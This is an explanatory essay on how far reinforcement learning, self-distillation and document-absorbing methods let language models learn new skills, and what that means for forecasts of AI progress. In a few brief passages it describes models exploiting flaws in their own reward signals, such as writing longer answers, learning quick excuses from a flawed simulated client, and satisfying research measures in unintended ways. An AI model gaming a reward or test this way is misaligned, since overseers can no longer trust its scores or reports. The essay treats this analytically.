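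Much of the disagreement may come from testing models at different starting points. According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), the effect of RLVR depends largely on whether the model can already do each step of a task and whether it ever completes the whole task. If it sometimes succeeds, RLVR can make it reliable. If it can do every step but never combines them, it may get no rewards to learn from. Qu found this in three small models, and RLVR started working after they were given a modest number of worked examples of the combination. If the model can't do one of the steps, the developer has to teach that step first.

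Other experiments fit this account. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models individual operations and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them to combine those operations. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced real gains only when pretraining had barely covered the task and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could do.

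Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had practised with, but still struggled with some arrangements, especially nested ones like a − (b × (c + d)). *OMEGA* (2025) found that models improved at separate mathematical skills but often couldn't combine them, and almost never solved problems that needed a new strategy.

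RLVR can teach an agent more when tasks take many turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent to answer questions that required two searches, with the second depending on the first. Out of 100 questions, the trained agent solved five that the original had failed in 64 attempts, but could no longer solve one that the original had solved. That difference could be chance, since the agent also gained the ability to solve three mathematics problems and lost it for three others, without any training in mathematics. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems is stronger evidence, because nine of the questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after fine-tuning.

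In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the trained agent had a larger advantage over the original model. This advantage grew with the number of turns allowed and sometimes disappeared when there were few. Training had mainly taught the agent to recover from errors, rather than to choose better individual actions. When the researchers put both in identical situations, the trained agent chose the better action only 47% of the time in a coding task and 43% in a grid game. After they inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67% and 66%.

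Studies of models' internal calculations haven't settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were nearly inactive early in training and became active later.

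The distinction between new and more reliable abilities matters less for deep skills than one would expect from the dispute. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so with enough attempts it could play a perfect game of chess by luck. A player who finds the right move once in a thousand attempts is still a beginner, and mastery consists largely of finding it nearly every time. RLVR clearly produces this improvement in reliability. The dispute matters more for a new field, where the model may lack some of the necessary concepts and rarely or never succeed by chance.

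### Tasks that a model can repeat

Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that reinforcement learning needs tasks whose results a program can check and which the model can repeat many times under the same conditions. He calls tasks that meet the second condition "grindable". He developed the idea to explain why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though it is easy to check, for example, whether an online order went through. Models also see fewer images than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, but he thinks the difficulty of repeating the task is an underrated cause.

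For a coding task, a developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project and have an agent work on each. A thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them, but developers can build copies of popular websites instead. Gwern Branwen's *‘RL scaling’ directory* lists a 2025 press report about start-ups that were copying Amazon and Gmail for this purpose. Patel says building these copies currently takes too much labour, but he expects rapid progress once models can write accurate ones themselves.

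Nobody can copy the world in which a company grows or a candidate wins an election, or go back and change one decision to see what would have happened. The result may also take years. Lyndon Johnson's 1948 Senate campaign, for example, happened once, and a model can't run it another 15 times to find out which speech mattered. This is a problem for GRPO, which compares each rollout's reward with the mean of its group. With only one rollout, the reward equals the mean, so the advantage is zero.

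AI companies are betting that practice on enough repeatable tasks will produce general skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, that also work in business or politics. Patel considers this an open question. Zhu and colleagues' results offer some support, since recovering from errors is useful almost everywhere, but they tested each agent on the kind of task it had practised. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that the reasoning that models learn through RLVR helps much less with general questions than with problems that have checkable answers.

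Greenblatt thinks Patel exaggerates the difference between reinforcement learning and the way people learn at work. In his view, people mostly notice that something went well or badly, from a colleague's reaction or their own judgement, and adjust. An AI could learn from the same signals. It would learn more slowly because it is worse at judging its own work and gets less from each experience, but Greenblatt thinks these are differences of degree and that AI is improving on both. He suggests that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting tasks, and that companies haven't offered this because other improvements are easier.

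An AI's judgement of its own work also has to be robust to training, because the model will learn to exploit any flaw in it. Tang and colleagues saw a simple version of this problem. Their first training method gave longer answers more weight, and the model began to write longer answers even to easy questions it already got right.

When a reader asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more efficient, the reply was that little public evidence existed, but that companies had strong reasons to improve it and more capable models probably learn faster. *Ring-Zero* has since supported the claim about more capable models. Its trillion-parameter model scored 89% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, after 3,600 training steps, while a model with 104 billion parameters reached only 72% after 5,200. However, answers in this subject can be checked perfectly, and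 the gap Patel describes is widest where checking is poor.

### Learning from millions of users

Some products already learn from their users. Cursor, a program for writing code, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit. Its model trains on more than 400 million requests a day, learning which suggestions programmers accept. Cursor also uses reinforcement learning on real use to update Composer, its coding agent, as often as every five hours. It is therefore practical to change a model's weights frequently while people are using it.

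Tab can learn this way because every user helps answer the same question of whether a programmer will accept a particular edit. Each answer provides at most one bit of information, but Tab gets hundreds of millions of answers a day. A programmer who saw 400 suggestions a day would take about 2,700 years to provide that many.

Learning a workplace means learning many different things from few examples of each. A new employee might need to learn that one server has to restart before another, that a certain client dislikes phone calls, and that the finance director's approval takes a week. Some of these come up only a few times a year. Experience from other companies won't help and may mislead, because their servers and clients are different.

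Because customers share weights, a change that suits one could make the model worse for another. Giving each customer a LoRA adapter would avoid this, and adapters work almost as well as full training when the training is short. But an adapter doesn't provide more experience to learn from. Patel says he knows of no deployed model that changes its weights to learn different things for different users, because a session that would teach a person a lot contains too little data to train a model.

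### Does reinforcement learning cause less forgetting?

Several studies have found that reinforcement learning damages older abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found this across several tasks, model sizes and model families. The main reason was that the model learned from its own outputs (on-policy data). The advantage formula and any penalty for moving away from the original model mattered less.

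A simple example shows why on-policy data helps. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly by method A 30% of the time, and correctly by method B 10% of the time. Ideal reinforcement learning would remove the wrong answers and leave the other two in proportion, with A at 75% and B at 25%. Fine-tuning on an expert's solutions that all use method B would raise B to 100%. Both models would always be right, but the second would have changed more. Researchers measure such changes with the KL divergence:

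KL = Σ p_new × log₂(p_new / p_old)

The sum runs over the possible answers and comes to 1.3 bits for reinforcement learning and 3.3 bits for fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that this measure, calculated on the new task, predicted how much a model would forget after either kind of training. Methods that trained on the model's own outputs reached the same performance while changing the model less, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

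*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning had the least effect on general abilities, while fine-tuning usually harmed them, even when the training data included many solutions to each problem. Patel suggests that the small amount of information in each reward may be an advantage, because training changes the model only as much as necessary.

Supervised fine-tuning can gain some of the same benefit. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) had models rehearse old tasks using answers they had written themselves. When Qwen2.5-7B learned a series of tasks without rehearsal, its scores on the earlier ones fell by an average of 13.9 points. Replaying 10% of the old data this way reduced the drop to 0.7 points. Replaying 1% reduced it to 2.3 points, a little over half the drop with ordinary replay.

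These results probably overstate how safely a model could learn a deep skill. Tests of forgetting usually measure average scores, which can miss the narrowing that Chen and colleagues found with 256 attempts. The benefit also depends on the model already producing some good answers, because it learns from its own successes. If it always fails at a new task, the developer may have to start with someone else's examples, which tend to cause more forgetting.

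## Moving what was learned in context into the weights

A model can learn from a handful of examples in its context, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Changes to its weights last but normally take far more data. Several methods try to make lasting changes from little data. The model first learns from a small amount of material in its context, and training then changes its weights so that it behaves the same way without that material. Experiments in 2026 showed that a model can keep much of what it learned this way. The experiments have not produced a deep skill, partly because the model has to learn the skill in context first.

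### On-policy self-distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the two start as the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is extra text in its context. "On-policy" means the student trains on its own outputs.

Suppose an assistant has spent a long session learning how a company runs its servers. One round of training would then have four steps:

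1. The student gets a task from that work, without the record of the session, and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher gets the same task along with the record. It reads the student's attempt and, at each token, computes a probability for every token that could come next.
3. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. Gradient descent changes the student's weights to reduce the difference.

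Training therefore tries to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many attempts:

L(θ) = Σₜ D(p_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎), p_T(· | x, c, y₍<t₎))

Here x is the task, c is the record of the session, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the attempt before token t. The student, with weights θ, predicts p_θ, and the teacher predicts p_T. D, usually some form of KL divergence, measures the difference between the two.

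For example, the student might write "First restart the" and give "web" a probability of 80% and "database" 20%. The teacher has a record in its context that the database must come first, so it gives "web" 10% and "database" 90%. The divergence at that token is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9), or about 2 bits. Where the record makes no difference to the prediction, the divergence is close to zero and training changes little.

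The simplest alternative to self-distillation is to fine-tune the model on the transcript of the session. Patel objects in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that nobody gets better at a job by memorising everything that happened each day. Self-distillation instead concentrates on the points where the experience would change what the model does. Unlike RLVR, it gives the student feedback on every token rather than one reward per attempt, and it doesn't need a program that can check the result.

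### How much the student learns

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with experts' worked examples as the extra context. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right software tool on 42% of test problems by itself and on 100% when it could see an example answer to each problem. After self-distillation, the student did better on new problems in tool use, chemistry and medicine than a model fine-tuned directly on the same examples.

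The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. They then asked it both direct questions about the articles and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
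| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

The indirect questions matter because fine-tuned models often can't use a new fact to answer a question that doesn't ask for it directly. Self-distillation nearly eliminated this problem here, but it took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about facts, but its teacher models had learned the facts through fine-tuning instead of reading them in context.

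An agent at work usually has no expert to copy and has to learn from its own trial and error. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, tested whether trial and error is enough, using 749 software tasks and six text adventure games. The agent tried each task repeatedly, with its earlier attempts in context. The teacher then read a condensed record of these attempts, went back through them, and wrote what it would now do at each point. The student learned to predict those decisions without seeing the condensed record. This method is off-policy because the teacher writes the decisions, but it needs no further practice in the real environment.

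| Method | Software tasks solved | Average game score |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Training on the transcript | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Training on the teacher's decisions | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| Experience kept in context | 76.4% | 45.6 |

Training on the transcript barely helped, as Patel's argument predicts. Reinforcement learning also did worse than the new method, reaching 17.7% on the software tasks even with 9.6 times as many attempts, and 29.9 on the games with 57 times as many.

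However, these scores come from the same tasks that the agent had practised. The record for each software task included a successful attempt, so the student could do well by remembering the solution. On 494 new software tasks, its success rate rose only from 4.6% to 8.8%. The gain was about as large for unfamiliar codebases as for familiar ones, so the student learned something general, but this general learning accounts for only a small part of the 46-point improvement on the practised tasks.

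### How much it forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on their three subjects in turn, and it kept its skill in each. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a version of self-distillation called SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts. The paper reports that SDPO balances learning and forgetting better than GRPO, the common form of reinforcement learning.

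Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite when they trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another. SDPO learned faster at first, reaching 56% in mathematics compared with 45% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its scores had fallen to 34% in mathematics, about where it started, and 10% in tool use, far below where it started. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

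This is partly explained by how the teacher changes during training. If the teacher's weights never change, it falls behind as the student improves. If they follow the student's closely, the teacher picks up the student's errors and reinforces them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the version whose teacher followed the student fastest saw its score fall to near zero after the third subject. When they trained on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only occasionally, but by the same total amount, raised the average score from 65% to 72%.

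Self-distillation can also make a model less likely to check its work. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models full solutions to mathematics problems. All five reasoning models they trained scored lower on competition mathematics, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. A teacher that can see the solution has little need to recheck its steps, so it gives a low probability to words such as "wait" that begin a check. The student learned to write fewer of these words, even though it still needed to check its steps because it couldn't see the solution.

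Shenfeld and colleagues found that a reasoning model improved from 31% to 44% on medical questions, possibly because their examples contained answers without reasoning. Kaur and colleagues also found less damage when the teacher was given only the final answer. *Distill Skills into Weights, Not Prompts* (2026) takes this further by giving the teacher a short card with a general principle, when to use it and common mistakes. A model could recover the answer from the matching card only 5% of the time, compared with 94% from a full solution, so the teacher still has to reason.

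Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) did 1,200 training runs in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* to find out why studies of self-distillation disagree. The best settings depended on the task and the model, so two studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same setting. In most cases, models learned the new task best with ordinary fine-tuning, but they also forgot more of what they already knew.

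### The teacher has to learn it first

Self-distillation can pass on only what the teacher gains from its context. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026), which used the method for financial reasoning, describes the limit as whatever a hint can draw out of the model's pretraining. Updating the teacher between rounds raises that limit but doesn't remove it. Shenfeld and colleagues' results also depended on how well the model learned in context. In chemistry, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion.

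A second limit applies when the student has to learn from its own attempts. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, selected mathematics problems that a model had failed 128 times. The teacher did much better on these problems with its extra context. On-policy training, which uses the student's own attempts, barely helped the student, but training on solutions the teacher wrote helped a lot.

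This is because the teacher can only correct what the student writes. If the right solution starts with a step the student never takes, the teacher can make that step more likely, but it can't help with later steps until the student starts taking the first. Hao and colleagues tested this with invented facts whose answers were 4 to 32 tokens long, and on-policy training took longer to teach the longer answers. Gou and colleagues saw the same problem in two of their games, where on-policy training kept 9% and 0.4% of the gain from context, compared with 97% and 98% when the teacher wrote the decisions.

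This matters most for skills that conflict with what the model already does. In two tasks, Zuin and colleagues changed a familiar rule without telling the student. One task used base 9 for all numbers, and the other turned the compass by 90 degrees, so "down" meant left. Students learned these tasks much better from attempts the teacher wrote than from their own, with almost no extra forgetting. Hao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the teacher rewrites only the part of a student's attempt that went wrong. This method outperformed the strongest alternatives by 2.65% to 7.46% in mathematics, coding and two agent tasks.

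Even a separate teacher may not teach a student new abilities. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that after on-policy distillation, small models' single-attempt scores never reached the scores they could already get with many attempts before it. Like much of RLVR, the training seems to have made existing abilities more reliable.

Putting thousands of master chess games in the teacher's context is useful only if the teacher plays better after reading them, because otherwise there is no improvement to distil.

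Repeated rounds of learning in context and training the result into the weights could still lead further than one round. AlphaZero improved in a similar way. Its network chose better moves with search than alone, so training moved the network's choices toward those of the search, and the improved network then made the search stronger. This could continue because search kept finding better moves than the network alone, and because the rules of chess gave every game a correct result. For a language model to keep improving this way, each new version would need to learn something in context that the previous version couldn't.

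Gou and colleagues ran five rounds on their six text games, clearing the context after each round. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 with 20 attempts per game. This shows that gains can accumulate in the weights, but the games were the same in every round. No published experiment seems to have taken a language model from beginner to expert in this way.

### Storing a document in weights or a small cache

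Self-distillation needs a new round of training for each body of experience. Three other methods are designed to absorb a long text faster or with fewer computing resources.

| Method | Input | Output | Main cost | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | The text the model is reading | Updated weights | Slower training before release | How well and how fast the model predicts text |
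| Doc-to-LoRA | A document | A LoRA adapter | Training a second network once | Recall, and questions about documents |
| Cartridges | A set of documents | A small trained cache | New training for each set | Questions about documents, and translation |

In end-to-end test-time training (TTT-E2E), the model updates its weights as it reads by predicting each next token, so it doesn't need a growing cache. This resembles training on a transcript, which worked badly for Gou and colleagues, but here developers prepare the model before release. They train its starting weights so that, after it has updated itself on the first part of a text, it predicts the rest well.

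NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* reports results for models with 3 billion parameters. With 128,000 tokens of context, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer. It ran 2.7 times faster at that length and 35 times faster at 2 million tokens. The preparation currently makes training on short contexts 3.4 times slower. The post reports no test of whether the model can recall a particular detail or has learned a skill. NVIDIA expects models to keep using retrieval for details.

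*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to generate LoRA adapters. The main model reads a document once, and the second network converts the main model's activations into an adapter in less than a second. The second network was trained to make the main model answer with the adapter as it would with the document in context. This approximates self-distillation without a separate training run for each document.

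The researchers used a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. When it had to recall a number hidden in a long text, its accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, although its context window held only 8,000. On questions about short passages, it scored about 82% as well as a model with the passage in context. The figure was about 91% when it had to apply a passage to a new situation, but only about 66% when it had to count or calculate. Training a separate adapter on 100 practice questions took over ten minutes per passage and gave worse results.

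Later work has extended the idea to larger models and to agents. *Internalizer* (2026) produces adapters for a model with 284 billion parameters. The adapted model correctly predicted the next token of an unseen document 85% of the time when given the preceding text, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This measures how well the model can reproduce the document, but *Internalizer* leaves tests on real tasks for later. *vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters to update an agent's weights after a supervisor comments on its work, which is closer to learning on the job.

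Cartridges, which Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2025, store information from a set of documents in a small set of trained keys and values, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The model first writes practice conversations about the documents. Training on these conversations then produces keys and values that lead the model to make the same predictions as it would with the documents in context. A program can load the cartridge at the start of any session. The team reported that cartridges worked as well as the full text and used about 39 times less memory. At that rate, a 100,000-token manual would need less than 1 GB on Llama 3 70B instead of 33 GB. Because each set of documents needs its own training, the method makes most sense when many people will ask about the same documents.

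Translating Kalamang from about 484,000 tokens of material was the cartridge test most like learning a skill, but models may do it largely by matching example sentences. Both Doc-to-LoRA and Cartridges train a model to behave as if it had the documents in its context, so neither is likely to teach it much that it couldn't have learned by reading them in context. They make in-context learning last longer and use fewer computing resources, which is valuable for a company's manuals but doesn't solve the problem of learning a deep skill such as chess.

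### Exercises and simulations that the model makes itself

A model can learn more from limited experience by turning it into training material. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write out the implications of a passage, then fine-tuned it on what it had written. Without the passage in context, the model answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. As the researchers trained the model on more passages, it began to forget the earlier ones.

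Models can also write the lessons that self-distillation then moves into the weights. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a model solves problems, writes down general lessons without seeing the correct answers, and then trains to work as if it still had them in context. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) applies this to records collected on the user's side, so the developer can train the model without access to the user's systems. Training would move faulty lessons into the weights too.

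Patel proposes a more ambitious method he calls dreaming, in which the model would build simulations of its user's work and practise in them, much as EfficientZero plays out possible futures before each move. Coding assistants already have a command that summarises a long session. Patel imagines another that would use a huge amount of computing power to build practice environments and train in them. He calls the idea much more speculative than self-distillation. He distinguishes it from a "dreaming" feature found in leaked source code for Claude Code, and guesses that feature will only write notes.

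Nobody appears to have demonstrated dreaming for a real job, but an experiment by Gou and colleagues tests a small part of it. They had a model simulate how five text games would respond, so that the teacher could continue playing from points in the record. When the teacher made just one decision at each point, which required no simulated response, the student kept 84% of the gain from context on average. When the teacher made two decisions with one simulated response between them, the student kept 57%. It kept 19% with simulated runs of up to 100 decisions, which they reported for only one game.

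Errors accumulate quickly in a long simulation. If each simulated response is right 95% of the time, all 99 responses in a run of 100 decisions will be right about 0.6% of the time. Simulation helped in one of the five games, where the student scored better than the agent with its experience in context. In another, the student did slightly worse than it would have without training.

Practice would also strengthen whatever habits work in the simulation. If a simulated client always accepts the first explanation for a late delivery, an agent that practises on that client will learn to give quick excuses. Game programs can correct such errors by comparing their predictions with what happens next in the real game. In a workplace, the real client's reaction may come weeks later, and the agent may have only a few clients to learn from. Dreaming could make good use of an accurate simulation, but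 building one for an unfamiliar field requires much of the understanding that the model lacks.

### What deployed assistants do

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have released a leading assistant that updates its weights from one user's or company's work. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* states that no frontier model learns from use in this way, and Patel knows of none that learns different things for different users. Both sources were written by outside observers earlier in the year, so they can't rule out private tests or more recent changes.

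Several existing products are easy to confuse with moving what was learned in context into the weights. The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude save text and put it back into the context. Fine-tuning services can give a company its own version of a model, but someone has to prepare the data and start each round. Cursor updates its models from real use, but all its customers share the updated models.

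Laboratories have talked about this kind of learning more than they have announced products that use it. Amodei's prediction about continual learning didn't depend on changing the weights, since longer contexts would also count. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Jeff Dean of Google has mentioned Titans as something future Gemini models could use. Titans is a design whose memory module updates its own weights as it reads. Its largest published test used a model with only 760 million parameters. Some of the research on self-distillation also comes from companies that have their own assistants. Gou and colleagues' work involved ByteDance and used its in-house models, and several of Hao's colleagues work at Tencent.

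Serving different weights to every user would be expensive, because developers save money by processing many users' requests together through the same weights. A full copy of Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB, so copies for a million users would take up 140 million GB. Adapters are far smaller, but the developer still has to track them and load the right one for each request. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore expects the first uses to be ones where many people share an update, such as a company paying for a model that keeps learning from its code and internal messages.

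Private weights would also be harder to correct than notes. Someone can find and delete an assistant's wrong note about a client. If the mistake is in the weights, the company may notice only that the assistant keeps treating the client badly, and may have to restore an older version and lose everything the assistant has learned since.

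## What the limits mean for forecasts of AI progress

So far, models have become expert at new things only with a lot of data or practice. How much this slows AI progress depends on how much valuable work requires faster learning. It also depends on whether AI research requires it. If it doesn't, automated researchers might find a way for models to learn faster.

### Common skills and local ones

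Suppose a developer spends $1 million teaching a model a skill. If customers use the skill in 10 million sessions, the teaching costs 10 cents a use. If they use it in only 1,000 sessions, it costs $1,000 a use. Teaching the skill is worthwhile if the model then works more cheaply than a person:

F/n + c < h

Here F is the cost of teaching the skill, n is the number of uses, c is the cost of running the model once, and h is what a person charges for the same task. The last column of the table is calculated with c = $1 and h = $50.

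| Cost of teaching | Per use over 10 million uses | Per use over 1,000 uses | Uses needed to beat a person on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 10 cents | $1,000 | About 20,400 |
| $10,000 | 0.1 cents | $10 | About 200 |
| $100 | 0.001 cents | 10 cents | 3 |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show that more efficient learning would make it worthwhile to teach many rare tasks that are too expensive to teach now. It would make little difference to very common tasks, for which even $1 million is cheap.

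In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel accepts the argument about common tasks. He imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub before they can program. Nobody would pay to train that person, because they could then work on only one project at a time. A model that needs the same training can use it in billions of sessions.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, takes his example of a local task from a dinner conversation. A biologist's work included deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher at the table said a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody would build a training program for one laboratory's slides and then another for its next small task. He thinks people are valuable at work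 largely because they can learn such things from an explanation or from their own experience.

The macrophage task may be easier than Patel suggests, because a model that already knows what the cells look like might need only a dozen labelled slides in its context. The cost argument applies fully only to skills that few people need and that a model can't pick up from its context. Knowing what one video channel's audience enjoys may be such a skill. Tastes also change, so the developer would have to keep paying to update the model.

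Estimates of how much work is local differ widely. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. He was disagreeing with Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken, who expected companies to automate white-collar work within five years even without further progress, because they could easily collect data on each type of task. Neither based his estimate on a count of local tasks.

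### What the companies' spending suggests

AI companies spend heavily on teaching models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued in December 2025 that this spending counts against forecasts of rapid progress, because it would be pointless if models were soon going to learn on the job. He added that if they won't soon learn this way, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, is not close.

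He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades. For those systems, programmers wrote experts' knowledge directly into code, whereas experts now supply thousands of worked examples for a model to imitate. Millidge sees the effort this takes as a sign that models still lack the central ability to learn.

Patel considers two replies. The first is that companies need this training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the learning problem. He answers that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides. The second is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every customer's copy learn it separately. Patel agrees for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company.

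Another weakness in his argument is that a company that expects models to learn on the job in two years would still pay for a skill that earns back its cost in six months. The spending is therefore good evidence that models can't learn these skills on the job now, but weak evidence about when they will. The blogger Zvi (2026) similarly argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that companies use this training because it clearly works, while learning on the fly doesn't yet, and because a new model would soon replace the one that had learned.

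One reader of Millidge's essay suggested that AI companies might be the efficient learners. They find a valuable skill that models lack, collect training data for it and add it to the next model. This process could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if each model learned far less efficiently than a person. AI is also starting to do some of this work. If we treat the company as the learner, AI has improved at mathematics over two years faster than any student does. The reader wasn't sure this view was right, and wanted an estimate of what it would cost to give every major occupation the attention that mathematics and coding have had. That estimate would be more informative than the total that companies spend today.

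### Would automated research solve the problem?

In a June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI could learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar role. He saw no obvious way to add such learning to current models, but he thought seven years was a long time, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

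Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the widely read scenario AI 2027, replied that he would put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028. He and Patel roughly agreed about the taxes. Kokotajlo expected AI to surpass the best human programmers at about that time, which would speed up AI research. AI would then take over the rest of the research and speed it up again, so a discovery otherwise expected in 2032 would arrive before the end of 2028. In his scenario, the transition is gradual. Companies fine-tune their models on recent work every week, and later every day, until they find a better method. Cursor's frequent updates already look somewhat like this, although all its customers share them.

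Greenblatt expected dramatic change around 2032, but he thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. Developers could compensate for inefficient learning by building many practice environments and using a lot of computing power where feedback is scarce. They could also train a model once on far more data than any person sees, then run many copies.

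In December 2025, Patel called a similar idea "super implausible". He doubted that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could find an algorithm that people had been trying to find for most of a century. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

Patel had changed his mind by November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Such an AI would presumably learn on the job too, so this forecast implies on-the-job learning before 2032.

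Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had taken 88 hours to solve one of the famous Millennium Prize problems. Toby Ord, a philosopher, objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies care more about whether a method works than about the theory behind it. He also argues that new methods often combine existing ideas, which models do well. For example, many researchers understood the uses of attention before the transformer appeared in 2017, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

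Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that GPT-6 still can't be his video editor, and he doesn't conclude that models have started to learn like people. But he expects rapid progress in AI research because a program can check many of its results, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. One critic, Cindy Wu, answered that the hard part is choosing a measure that a model can't satisfy in some unintended way. Patel suggested more general tests, including how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. The ARC-AGI-3 results show why Wu's objection matters, since a high score on games that need no long practice may be weak evidence that a model can learn to edit videos.

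Another risk is that automated research would improve models without making them learn more efficiently. Patel commissioned a study of pretraining data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which attributed more of the progress to better data than to better model designs. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text. He takes this as good news for automation, since AI researchers can do such work without being experts in other fields. But a model trained on better data may still need a lot of data to learn a new skill.

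In an online discussion with Byrnes and others, Nesov said that AGI would probably arrive as developers scaled language models from about ten trillion parameters to a quadrillion, with RLVR supplying the deep skills. But without a breakthrough in learning, he expected "a hobbled kind of AGI" that learned deep skills slowly and would not quickly lead to superintelligence or to a takeoff, a period in which AI improves itself very fast.

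The disagreement between Nesov and Patel depends partly on whether AI research requires new deep skills. If most progress comes from trying many variations on known methods, models with today's skills could do much of the research. If a better learning method depends on a new theory, the automated researchers may need the fluency that Nesov doubts they can acquire. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, is closer to Nesov's view. He expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, which would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

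### Practice that only the world can provide

Even an efficient learner needs some data. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in most fields, because AI companies lack the necessary practice data and in many cases nobody has it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

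For most jobs, the available text describes the work or gives advice about it, but doesn't record anyone doing it. Reed compares training on this text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion, but it isn't a great player. Programming is unusual because published code is the work itself. Even a thousandfold gain in learning efficiency wouldn't help a model in a field with no useful data.

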